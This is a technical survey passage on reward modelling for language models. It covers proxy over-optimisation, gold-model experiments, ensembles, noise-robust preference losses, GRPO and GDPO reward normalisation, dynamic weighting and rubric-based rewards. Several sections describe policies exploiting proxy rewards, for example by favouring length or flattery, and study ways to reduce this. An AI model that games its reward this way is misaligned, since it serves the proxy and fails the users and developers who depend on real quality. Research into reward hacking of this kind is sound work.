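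Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found a possible case of copied bias in RewardBench. On one category of difficult chat prompts, their best model scored 85.7%, while a competitor, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 91.4%. The gap was at most 2.2 points on the three subsets with human labels, but between 10.8 and 19.2 points on the three subsets labelled by GPT-4. The competitor's training data included comparisons judged by GPT-4, so it may have learned GPT-4's preferences. This explanation favours Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' own model, and the subsets may differ in other ways. But if they are right, any weights chosen using RewardBench partly reflect GPT-4's preferences.

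### When a proxy leaves something out

A proxy can also fail when every label is correct, if it omits something that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved how this happens under the following assumptions:

- The user's true utility depends on several attributes, and more of any attribute is better.
- All the attributes draw on a limited resource, so at the limit the system can increase one only by reducing another.
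- Each attribute has a minimum value.
- The proxy increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.

If the system keeps raising its proxy score until it settles, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly without lowering the proxy score and use the freed resource to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy score, so the system could not yet have reached the best state.

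Suppose a health assistant has 300 words to divide among an explanation, instructions and warnings. The user's utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three lengths, measured in hundreds of words, so each extra word in a part adds less than the one before. The proxy omits the term for warnings.

| Explanation | Instructions | Warnings | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 200 | −1.83 | −1.14 |
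| 50 | 50 | 200 | −1.39 | −0.69 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 140 | 140 | 20 | 0.67 | −0.94 |
| 149 | 149 | 2 | 0.80 | −3.11 |

At first, optimising the proxy helps the user, because the assistant was giving too many warnings. After the third row, the proxy keeps improving but the user's true utility falls, and by the last row it is lower than at the start. In this example, true utility falls without limit as the warnings disappear. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give necessary and sufficient conditions for such unlimited losses. If utility has a lower bound, the loss is limited.

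The theorem depends heavily on its assumption about resources. If better explanations also made the warnings clearer without using more resources, an omitted attribute could improve along with the proxy. The theorem also describes a system that optimises without limit, whereas developers usually stop training early or add a KL penalty.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to the set-up help. One is to make the system leave the omitted attributes as they were. Any gain in the proxy then raises true utility, as long as the proxy matches the user's utility on the included attributes. Starting from the first row, the assistant would keep its 200 words of warnings and divide the other 100 evenly, which raises true utility from −1.14 to −0.69. But it would never reach the optimum, and it would have to recognise and preserve qualities that nobody put into the reward.

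The other change is to let the user revise the proxy over time. A well-chosen proxy increases true utility for a while, and the user can replace it before utility starts to fall. The two changes can be combined. Starting from 50 words of explanation, 50 of instructions and 200 of warnings, the user could hold the instructions fixed and ask for the best balance of explanation and warnings. This gives 125, 50 and 125 words and a true utility of −0.25. Holding the warnings fixed next gives 87.5, 87.5 and 125 words and a utility of −0.04. Repeating these steps approaches the optimum, although each proxy covers only two attributes.

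### Gold reward models

The theorem doesn't show how soon the decline begins in a real model. To measure it, experimenters have to know the true objective, which is impossible with human raters alone. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, solved this by letting a reward model stand in for the truth. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a large "gold" reward model on human comparisons.
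2. Use it, in place of people, to label pairs of new answers.
3. Train a proxy reward model on those labels.
4. Optimise a policy against the proxy, and track its gold score.

Their gold model had six billion parameters, and the proxies had between three million and three billion. They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy produces n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself changes. For both, they measured the distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

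Best-of-n: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how much the gold score improves at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce the gain as d grows. Both depend on the proxy and the method. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at e (about 2.7) times that distance.

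Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling. The gold score then peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. Losing the whole gain would require choosing from about 24 million answers per prompt. Best-of-n sampling is relatively safe because optimising hard with it takes so many samples, whereas reinforcement learning has no such natural limit.

Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. In these experiments, a KL penalty acted much like stopping training earlier and did not improve the gold score that a policy reached at a given distance.

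### Ensembles and non-negative weights

Training several reward models and distrusting answers on which they disagree can make a proxy harder to exploit. Suppose three models score an ordinary answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and a strange one 0, 1 and 5. Both answers average 2, but their lowest scores are 1.9 and 0, so training on the lowest score favours the ordinary answer. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) used the gold-model design and found that cautious rules of this kind greatly reduced over-optimisation, even with 25% of the labels flipped. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, because all the members can make the same mistake.

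More recent results are also modest. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compares an ensemble with a standard reward model and with the paper's own method, BNRM. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for two small language models, each trained on 40,000 or 400,000 preference pairs.

| | Gemma 2B, 40,000 | Gemma 2B, 400,000 | Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 | Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 |
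|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.5% | 68.2% | 75.7% | 77.5% |
| Ensemble | 65.2% | 67.0% | 77.8% | 78.2% |
| BNRM | 72.5% | 73.2% | 79.7% | 79.5% |

The ensemble gained at most about two points and did worse than a single model in one case. InfoRM, an earlier method designed to discard information irrelevant to the preference, came close to BNRM in most of these tests and beat it in the last, with 80.7%.

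BNRM also uses a weighted sum, but it learns the terms as well as the weights. For each answer, it estimates the strength of many hidden factors and multiplies each by a weight that is the same for all answers. Neither the factors nor the weights can be negative, and the training objective pushes most of them towards zero. The model treats both as uncertain, with a range of plausible values. Ideally, a factor that reflects only the answer's length gets a weight near zero and has almost no effect on the reward.

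On a test where the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length was 0.12 for BNRM and 0.49 for the standard model. With 40% of the training labels flipped, BNRM performed about as well as a standard model trained with 10% to 20% flipped. Duan and colleagues also ran a gold-model test with best-of-n sampling, and report that the standard model's choices drifted away from the gold reward as optimisation increased, while BNRM's did not. But sparsity alone doesn't separate biases from genuine preferences. If raters consistently reward flattery, a flattery factor explains their choices well, so the model is likely to keep it.

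### Noise-robust losses

Another approach is to include labelling errors in the training loss. If p is the model's probability that the labelled winner is truly better, and ε is the chance that someone flipped the label, the probability of the recorded label is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Xu and colleagues train on this probability instead of p. Their method, FA-DPO, estimates ε for each pair from features such as answer length, whereas earlier methods used the same ε for every pair. They prove that, if the estimated error rates are accurate, training on flipped labels has the same solution as training on clean ones.

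If ε is 0.2 and the model assigns the label only a 10% probability of being right, the label has 23% of its usual influence. At ε = 0.5 the label has no influence, and above 0.5 training pushes the model towards the opposite label.

Xu and colleagues tested the method by flipping up to 40% of the labels in two datasets. The table compares FA-DPO with ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO) on a model with one billion parameters. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that the trained model ranks correctly. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which another language model judges the trained model's answer better than the answer from the model before preference training.

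| Method and share flipped | UltraFeedback accuracy | UltraFeedback win rate | HH_Golden accuracy | HH_Golden win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 0% | 68.2% | 67.0% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| DPO, 10% | 61.8% | 60.1% | 93.5% | 34.1% |
| DPO, 40% | 51.9% | 64.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% |
| FA-DPO, 0% | 73.1% | 66.9% | 99.6% | 88.7% |
| FA-DPO, 40% | 70.8% | 69.8% | 98.8% | 78.6% |

FA-DPO held up far better, but the test favours it because the researchers chose which labels to flip with a logistic model of the pair's features, and FA-DPO estimates errors with the same type of model. They made the task harder by giving FA-DPO only the length-based features, but real raters may err in ways that no such model describes.

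Like Cleanlab, the method treats a surprising label as a likely error, even if it expresses a minority's values. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A because of their values and 40% prefer B. The correction leaves the preference for A at 60% when ε is 0, but raises it to 67% when ε is 0.2 and to 100% when ε is 0.4, which removes the minority's preference entirely.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict the trained policy's quality?

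Accuracy and quality can diverge widely under ordinary DPO. On UltraFeedback, flipping 40% of the labels reduced accuracy almost to chance but lowered the win rate by less than three points. On HH_Golden, flipping 10% lowered accuracy by about five points and the win rate by 53.

Gold-model experiments support the same conclusion for separate reward models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different policies, partly because accuracy counts all errors equally, whereas optimisation pushes the policy towards the answers that the reward model overrates most. A few extreme errors on unusual answers barely affect accuracy but can dominate training.

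Razin and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identified another reason. They proved that however accurately a reward model ranks answers, training is slow if the model gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the policy usually produces. Suppose a policy gives the best answer, M, once in a thousand attempts, and otherwise gives K or L equally often.

| | K | L | M | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance of the reward |
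|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 | 0.0003 |
| Reward model 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 2 of 3 | 0.25 |

Reward model 2 wrongly ranks L above M, but the policy quickly learns from it to prefer L to K. With reward model 1, the policy has almost nothing to learn from until it happens to produce M. Reward model 2 therefore gives better results in a short training run, though reward model 1 may catch up in a long one. The variance depends on which answers the policy produces, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

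RewardBench 2 (Malik and colleagues, 2025) was an attempt to make benchmark scores more informative. It uses new prompts written by people, and in most tasks the reward model must pick the best of four answers instead of two. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. The new scores correlated strongly with results from best-of-n sampling but predicted results from reinforcement learning less reliably. In reinforcement learning, a high score did not guarantee good results, and reward models built on a different base model from the policy could do badly.

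The training method also affects the result. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used one reward model with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE, starting from the same language model. The resulting policies scored 58.6 and 85.0 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests judged by GPT-4-Turbo. Because no score for the reward model alone could have predicted both results, developers who want to compare weight settings have to train at least a small policy with each setting and have people judge the answers.

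### What a simulated truth leaves out

A gold model gives every answer one score, which is complete and undisputed by construction. The only errors in the labels are those that the experimenters add. The proxy is usually also a language model trained in a similar way, which may make the gold model's judgements easier to learn than people's. The gold model is itself only an approximation of human judgement, so a policy that moves far enough from its starting point may produce answers that both the proxy and the gold model overrate, and the experiment will then record a success.

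Experimenters can build some of the missing difficulties into the test. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) uses ArmoRM as the truth. It creates training preferences by mixing pairs of ArmoRM's 19 objectives in set proportions, then evaluates the trained models on five objectives, three of which were not used in training. This tests what happens to omitted qualities, but only those ArmoRM can score, so it would still miss delayed effects.

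Disputes are harder to simulate because the experimenters have to decide whose view counts as gold. In the earlier health assistant example, six clinicians gave caution a weight of 0.4 and four gave it 0.2. If training moves the policy from the short answer A to the more cautious answer B, the gold score rises from 0.70 to 0.80 under the majority's weights. Under the minority's weights it falls from 0.80 to 0.70, which looks exactly like over-optimisation.

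Disagreement returns when people replace the gold model. Duan and colleagues asked two experts to compare 50 randomly chosen pairs of answers, each with one answer from the trained policy and one from the original model. Both experts preferred the trained policy about half the time. But one preferred the original model in 42% of cases and called 6% ties, while the other preferred it in 20% and called 30% ties.

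## What happens in training when the weights are changed

Changing a reward weight often affects the trained model less than the size of the change would imply, and sometimes not at all. One reason is that common training methods rescale the rewards before updating the model, which can cancel the effect of the new weight.

### From rewards to a training signal

Many developers train language models with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, it takes four steps:

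1. The policy writes a group of answers, often between 4 and 16.
2. A program scores every answer and adds up the weighted reward terms.
3. It subtracts the group's mean from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the totals spread. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The larger the advantage, the stronger the push.

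Each answer is compared with the others, so developers don't need a second model to estimate how well the policy should do on each prompt. But dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the differences. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, shows this effect with two answers and two rewards that are either 0 or 1.

| Rewards of answer 1 | Rewards of answer 2 | Totals | Advantage of answer 2 under GRPO | With each reward normalised separately |
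|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0, 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0, 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1, 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under GRPO, an answer that earns both rewards is reinforced no more strongly than an answer that earns one. The paper's method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group, multiplies the results by the weights and adds them up. It then rescales the sums across all the prompts in the batch, so that the signal doesn't grow with the number of rewards. Without the rescaling, some training runs failed.

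Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO gives a signal when three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so their totals are equal. With equal weights, however, the two normalised rewards are equal and opposite for each answer. They cancel, and GDPO gives no signal here either.

Leaving out the division would also distinguish a lead of one point from a lead of two. But in a test on calling software tools, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way never learned the required output format.

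### What separate normalisation does to the weights

Dividing reward k by its spread σₖ within the group amounts to training with a weight of

wₖ / σₖ

which differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose a group has 16 answers, of which 8 are correct and 15 are within a length limit, and the two rewards have equal weights. The spread is 0.5 for correctness and 0.24 for length, so one point for length counts about twice as much as one point for correctness. If the one overlong answer is correct, GDPO discourages it more strongly than the short wrong ones. This changes only if the developer sets the length weight below about 0.48.

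*BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that GRPO gives the same advantage to any two answers in a group with the same weighted total, while normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, generally doesn't. The paper counts this in favour of separate normalisation, because a single total doesn't show how much each reward contributed. This is reasonable if the weights are only a rough guide. But if they specify how much each quality is worth, answers with equal totals should get equal advantages, and GDPO departs from the specified weights whenever one reward varies more than another.

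This makes GRPO and GDPO hard to compare fairly, since the same nominal weights have different effects in each. In the tool-calling test, correctness ranged from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1, so the plain sum probably gave format little influence. Over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and the share of answers in the correct format was 76.3% with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. Some of this gain may come from GDPO's larger effective weight on format rather than from a more precise signal. A fairer test would compare GDPO with GRPO at several weights on format.

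### The weight sweep

Liu and colleagues tested the weights directly on mathematics problems. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model with seven billion parameters, for 500 steps, generating 16 answers per problem. The model received one reward for a correct final answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and varied the weight on length. The table shows results on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest.

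| Weight on length | GRPO: correct | GRPO: over the limit | GDPO: correct | GDPO: over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Before this training, the model got 55.4% right and exceeded the limit in 85.6% of its answers. Cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and the small changes didn't follow the order of the weights. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect, and more than 95% of answers still stayed within the limit. The contest has 30 problems, so differences of a point or two in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

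Liu and colleagues attribute this to length being much easier to learn than correctness. When they trained a smaller model with equal weights, it reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell.

GRPO's division by the spread is another possible explanation. Suppose four answers to a prompt are all correct, and two of them are within the length limit. If length has a weight of w, the totals are 1 + w for the short answers and 1 for the long ones. Subtracting the mean leaves w/2 and −w/2, and the standard deviation is 0.58w, so w cancels. The short answers get an advantage of 0.87 whether w is 1 or 0.01. The same happens when all four answers are wrong. The weight matters only in groups where correctness varies too. GDPO doesn't have this problem, because it applies the weight after normalising.

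*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports an extreme case in which language-model agents trained with GRPO received an extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. When this reward accounted for most of the variation within a group, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancelled the reward's coefficient. Training collapsed at every coefficient tested over a tenfold range, and the rescaled signal was about equally strong each time.

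The choice of fixed weights also made little difference in some of the baseline runs that Lu and colleagues compared with dynamic weighting. They trained the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B with GRPO. Raising the weight on conciseness from 0.25 to 0.375 and halving the weight on accuracy from 0.5 to 0.25 barely changed answer length (831 and 842 tokens) or accuracy (83.6% and 83.5%). In separate runs with a different learning-rate schedule, the same change shortened answers from 701 to 650 tokens.

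### Paying for length only when the answer is correct

Liu and colleagues then tried gating, which gives one reward only when another reaches a set level. The model received the length reward only if its answer was also correct. With equal weights and no gate, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both score 1. With the gate, wrong answers score 0, long correct answers 1 and short correct answers 2, so a wrong answer always scores lower than a correct one.

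| Weight on gated length | GRPO: correct | GRPO: over the limit | GDPO: correct | GDPO: over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 55.5% | 38.3% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

With equal weights, the gate raised GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% and raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. The gate changed the model's behaviour far more than any weight in the earlier sweep did.

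Liu and colleagues conclude that weights work more predictably after gating. The GRPO results support this, because each cut in the weight produced a similar increase in overlong answers. But with GDPO, nearly all of the increase came between weights of 1.0 and 0.75. Accuracy was 57.7% at three of the four weights, so the longer answers brought no benefit on this contest. GDPO's average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks did rise slightly, from 70.4% at a weight of 1.0 to 71.2% at 0.25.

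Using a gate is also a value judgement. This one gives no reward for brevity when the answer is wrong, so the model has no reason to stop early on problems it can't solve. That may be why overlong answers were much more common on AIME than on MATH, an easier benchmark, where only 1.4% of answers were overlong with GDPO and equal weights. A company that pays for every token might prefer wrong answers to be short.

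Run logs in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, also support gating. Four runs with variants of GDPO all failed to beat a baseline that combined gated rewards into a single score, and the guide attributes this to the additional rewards diluting the signal for correctness. This is weak evidence against GDPO itself, because the runs also changed other things and one ran out of memory.

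### Independent tests, and rewards that hardly vary

*Two is better than one* (2026) supports normalising rewards separately. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on two combined rewards, one of which measured the model's certainty about its own answers. Accuracy stayed at its peak with separate normalisation, but with a plain sum it peaked early and then gradually fell, because the reward with the larger spread dominated.

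Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, found a smaller advantage. They trained models to write code with seven rewards, including whether a program runs, whether it passes every test and how fast it is. The table shows the average pass rate on four coding benchmarks.

| Model size | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
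| 1.5 billion | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3 billion | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7 billion | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

GDPO and GRPO were level except at the largest size, where GDPO led by 1.6 points. CorrGRPO, the team's own method, came first every time. It keeps the weighted sum but divides it by a number that depends on how strongly the rewards correlate rather than how widely they spread. The divisor is the same for every answer in a group, so it preserves the exchange rates the developer set between rewards. If only one reward varies, the divisor is 1, so that reward's weight does not cancel out, as it would in GRPO.

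The main technical objection to separate normalisation is that it magnifies tiny differences when a reward is almost the same for every answer. A reward that is exactly the same for every answer contributes nothing. But suppose four answers have brevity scores of 0.700, 0.701, 0.699 and 0.700, and the differences are measurement noise. After normalisation, 0.701 becomes 1.22 and 0.699 becomes −1.22. If two of the four answers are correct, the normalised correctness scores are only 0.87 for the correct answers and −0.87 for the others, so noise in brevity can outweigh a real difference in correctness. In a plain sum with equal weights, the brevity scores would change the advantages by only about 0.002.

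*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a general version of this for GRPO with a single reward. When the variance of the reward falls by a factor of 100, the minimum noise in the update rises by the same factor, other things being equal. GDPO applies the same division to every reward, including any the model has nearly mastered.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which uses GDPO, relies on a small constant in the denominator as protection. The amount of protection depends on the constant's size. A typical default of one millionth would reduce the magnified brevity scores by about 0.1%. A constant of 0.1 would reduce them by 99%, but would also weaken useful signals from rewards with a small spread.

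GDPO's final rescaling can also strengthen updates as training progresses. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that when there is a single reward and it varies on only a quarter of the prompts in a batch, GDPO makes the advantages on those prompts twice as large as GRPO does. The paper's own method adjusts each reward's weight according to how far the model has mastered it.

### Adjusting the weights during training

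The first of Lu and colleagues' two methods for dynamic weighting multiplies the total reward by a factor based on the hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores the results so far have matched or beaten. With two objectives, it is an area. Suppose earlier versions of a model scored (0.8, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.7). Their rectangles, measured from (0, 0), cover an area of 0.47. A new version that scores (0.7, 0.6) adds 0.04, and the factor for the next step is

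0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(0.04) ≈ 0.56

A version that adds nothing gives a factor of 0.5, and the factor can't exceed 2.

On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the method improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% under GRPO with accuracy-focused weights, and shortened its answers from 701 to 619 tokens. With equal weights, accuracy fell slightly. But the factor is the same for every answer to a prompt, so standard GRPO divides it out. Unless the team used a different version of GRPO, these differences must have another cause, such as chance variation between runs. The factor remains in RLOO, which compares answers without dividing by the spread. With RLOO, the method improved all three objectives (accuracy, conciseness and clarity) for only one of three sets of weights.

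The second, gradient-based method does change the weights. It starts with equal weights and, at each step, calculates for objective i

Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

where gᵢ is the gradient for objective i alone. Iᵢ is large if the objective still has a strong effect on the model, or if improving it also improves the others. The method multiplies each weight by an exponential function of Iᵢ and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. During training, the weight on conciseness fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy.

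Under GRPO, this method matched the best accuracy from fixed weights (83.6%) with much shorter answers (650 tokens instead of 831). With REINFORCE, an older training algorithm, accuracy was 80.2%, against 76.4% for the best fixed weights. With RLOO, answers were shorter and clearer, but accuracy was a point lower than with the best fixed weights. These figures are averages over the undominated checkpoints from each run, so they aren't results for any single model. For two other models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shorter answers consistently meant lower accuracy, and neither method helped much.

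The gradient rule also depends on the scale of each score. If developers score brevity from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, its gradient becomes ten times as large, and the part of Iᵢ that comes from the gradient's own size becomes a hundred times as large. The method then tends to raise the weight on brevity, even though the new scale has already made brevity more influential.

### When one objective improves at another's expense

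Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, compared their own method with nine other ways of combining objectives, including plain fixed weights, the gradient-based method and the Tchebycheff rule. They count a run as showing interference if one objective falls clearly below its own peak while another improves. On mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, they found interference in 19 of 30 runs across three small models, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method, since 18 of those 19 runs used one of two Qwen2.5 models, and on Qwen3-1.7B only plain weighting caused interference.

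One Qwen2.5 model was trained on accuracy alone to check whether the other objectives were responsible for the lower accuracy. Its final accuracy was 53.5%, compared with 35.9% when trained on all three objectives with equal weights. The effect was stronger on some other tasks. In a summarisation test, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their coverage of the source text fell from 0.24 to 0.05.

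Lu and Jiang explain part of this with a covariance rule. For a small training step of size η, the expected change in objective m is approximately

η × Cov(rₘ, total reward)

where Cov is the covariance across the policy's current answers, averaged over prompts. It is positive if answers with a higher total also tend to score higher on objective m. For a weighted sum, it equals the sum of the weights times the covariances between rₘ and each reward.

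Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, half are short, and none of the short ones are correct. The variance of correctness is 0.16, and its covariance with brevity is −0.1. If both rewards have a weight of 1, the covariance of correctness with the total reward is 0.16 − 0.1 = 0.06, so accuracy rises. If brevity has a weight of 2 instead, that covariance is 0.16 − 0.2 = −0.04, so accuracy falls even though correctness has a positive weight. These covariances change as the policy changes, so a weight that is harmless at the start of training can become harmful later.

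The evidence for the rule is mixed. In a test of following instructions, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total on about 42% of the prompts and ended 0.04 below its starting value. But in the mathematics and summarisation tests, accuracy and coverage fell far below their peaks even though negative covariances were rare. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that the rule describes only the next step. They also derive conditions under which training can stall, for example when the model rarely produces the best answer.

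Their remedy, COVER, measures the covariance between each reward and the training signal, averages it over recent batches, and raises the reward's weight while the average is below a target. It never lowers a weight directly, but raising one shrinks the other rewards' shares of the total. The table shows results for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, using different targets for accuracy. A target of 0 amounts to plain weighting.

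| Target | Final accuracy | Drop from the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 14.9 points |
| 0.15 | 35.1% | 16.5 points |
| 0.20 | 38.9% | 12.8 points |
| 0.30 | 38.3% | 11.7 points |
| 0.40 | 43.5% | 10.1 points |

The best result came from a target that the covariance never reached, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step until it made up 74% of the total. COVER was then no longer responding to changes in the covariance, and a simple schedule of rising weights might do as well. The gain came with a drop in conciseness from 0.96 to 0.86. COVER did not prevent the collapse in summarisation.

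### What the automatic rules aim for

Each automatic method replaces a judgement about importance with another criterion. Lu and colleagues' gradient rule favours objectives that still have a strong effect on the model, and COVER favours objectives that the current training signal does little to improve. Neither property measures how much a user cares about an objective, because how easy a quality is to learn doesn't determine how much it matters.

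Methods can use conflicting criteria to change the weights. *JudgePanel* (2026) sets a target score for each reward, then raises the weight of rewards below target and lowers the weight of those above it. *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to choose the weights for each prompt. The network is steered partly towards weights that the policy can use easily, and partly towards reference weights that are higher for qualities on which the answer already scores well. If an answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, the reference weights are 88% for helpfulness and 12% for harmlessness. If both qualities had the same target, *JudgePanel* would instead give more weight to harmlessness.

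The methods differ partly in what the weights are for. In *Meta-Aligner*, the weights indicate to the policy which trade-off an answer represents, so that it can later follow weights supplied by a user, whereas in *JudgePanel* they determine what training should improve next. Neither set measures what users want. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, weights derived only from the reward scores gave worse results than random weights.

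*JudgePanel*'s targets are closer to a human judgement, because someone can say what score is good enough. COVER's covariance target is harder to justify this way, because few people could say what covariance between accuracy and a training signal they would accept.

### Required levels and averaged models

In earlier work, people could also set a required level instead of a weight. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues trained separate models of helpfulness and harmlessness and adjusted the balance between them during training. Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) also used Lagrange multipliers, which rise while the policy misses a required level and fall when the policy exceeds it.

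Lu and Jiang included a method of this kind in their comparison. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it finished with an accuracy of about 44% in a single run, while plain weighting averaged about 36% over three runs. But its accuracy still fell at least 10 points from its peak, and its answers were three to four times as long as COVER's. Whether this is a better compromise than plain weighting depends on how much someone values short answers.

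Rewarded soups, a method that Ramé and colleagues published in 2023, delays the choice of weights until after training. Developers train a separate copy of the model for each reward and then average the copies' parameters. A user who wants 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness gets

0.7 × (parameters of the helpful model) + 0.3 × (parameters of the harmless model)

Averaging models that were each trained on a different reward takes one training run per reward, but no further training when the reward weights change. The averaged model may differ from the one that training on the weighted sum of rewards would have produced.

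Xu and colleagues compared this approach with their own on summarisation and conversation, using models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The two were about equal on one pair of summary-quality scores, and theirs scored higher on most other comparisons. They included only some results for plain weighting because of the amount of training it needs, so the study provides little evidence on whether averaging matches it. The reward models that guided the training also produced the scores, so the scores would not reveal any over-optimisation.

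A third method in the same study, Rewards-in-Context, puts the desired scores in the prompt. Raising the weight on a quality sometimes lowered the model's score for it. Developers should check the results at several weights before offering users a control meant to adjust a quality.

The main experiments used models with at most eight billion parameters, and mostly rewards that a program can check, such as a correct final answer or a token count. These experiments can show whether a model follows its reward weights, but not whether those weights are right. Liu and colleagues set the 4,000-token limit themselves, and their results don't show whether users would want it, or would accept overlong answers 12% of the time in exchange for 4.6 more points on AIME.

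## Weighting the criteria of a rubric where there is no answer key

For requests such as health advice, where no program can check the answer, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to one particular prompt, and give each criterion a weight in points. A language model acting as judge then marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share met:

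R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (sum of the positive weights)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, and a total below zero counts as zero. The division makes rewards comparable across prompts whose rubrics differ in length.

The two answers about a three-day headache from the health-assistant example show how this works with an invented rubric.

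| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the warning signs that need urgent care | 10 | unmet | met |
| Names the most likely cause | 5 | met | met |
| Suggests a suitable remedy | 5 | met | met |
| Advises drinking enough water | 3 | unmet | unmet |
| Advises regular sleep | 3 | unmet | unmet |
| Advises breaks from screens | 3 | unmet | unmet |
| Suggests keeping a headache diary | 3 | unmet | unmet |
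| Recommends an appointment without saying when one is needed | −4 | unmet | met |

The positive weights add up to 32. Answer B scores (10 + 5 + 5 − 4)/32 = 0.50, and answer A scores 10/32 = 0.31.

### Where the points come from

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI left most of the weighting to language models. For each medical or scientific prompt, a model read a reference answer, wrote 7 to 20 criteria and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers then set the weight for each label by hand, giving 1.0 to essential criteria, 0.7 to important ones, 0.3 to optional ones and 0.9 to pitfalls. They worded pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so their rubrics needed no negative weights.

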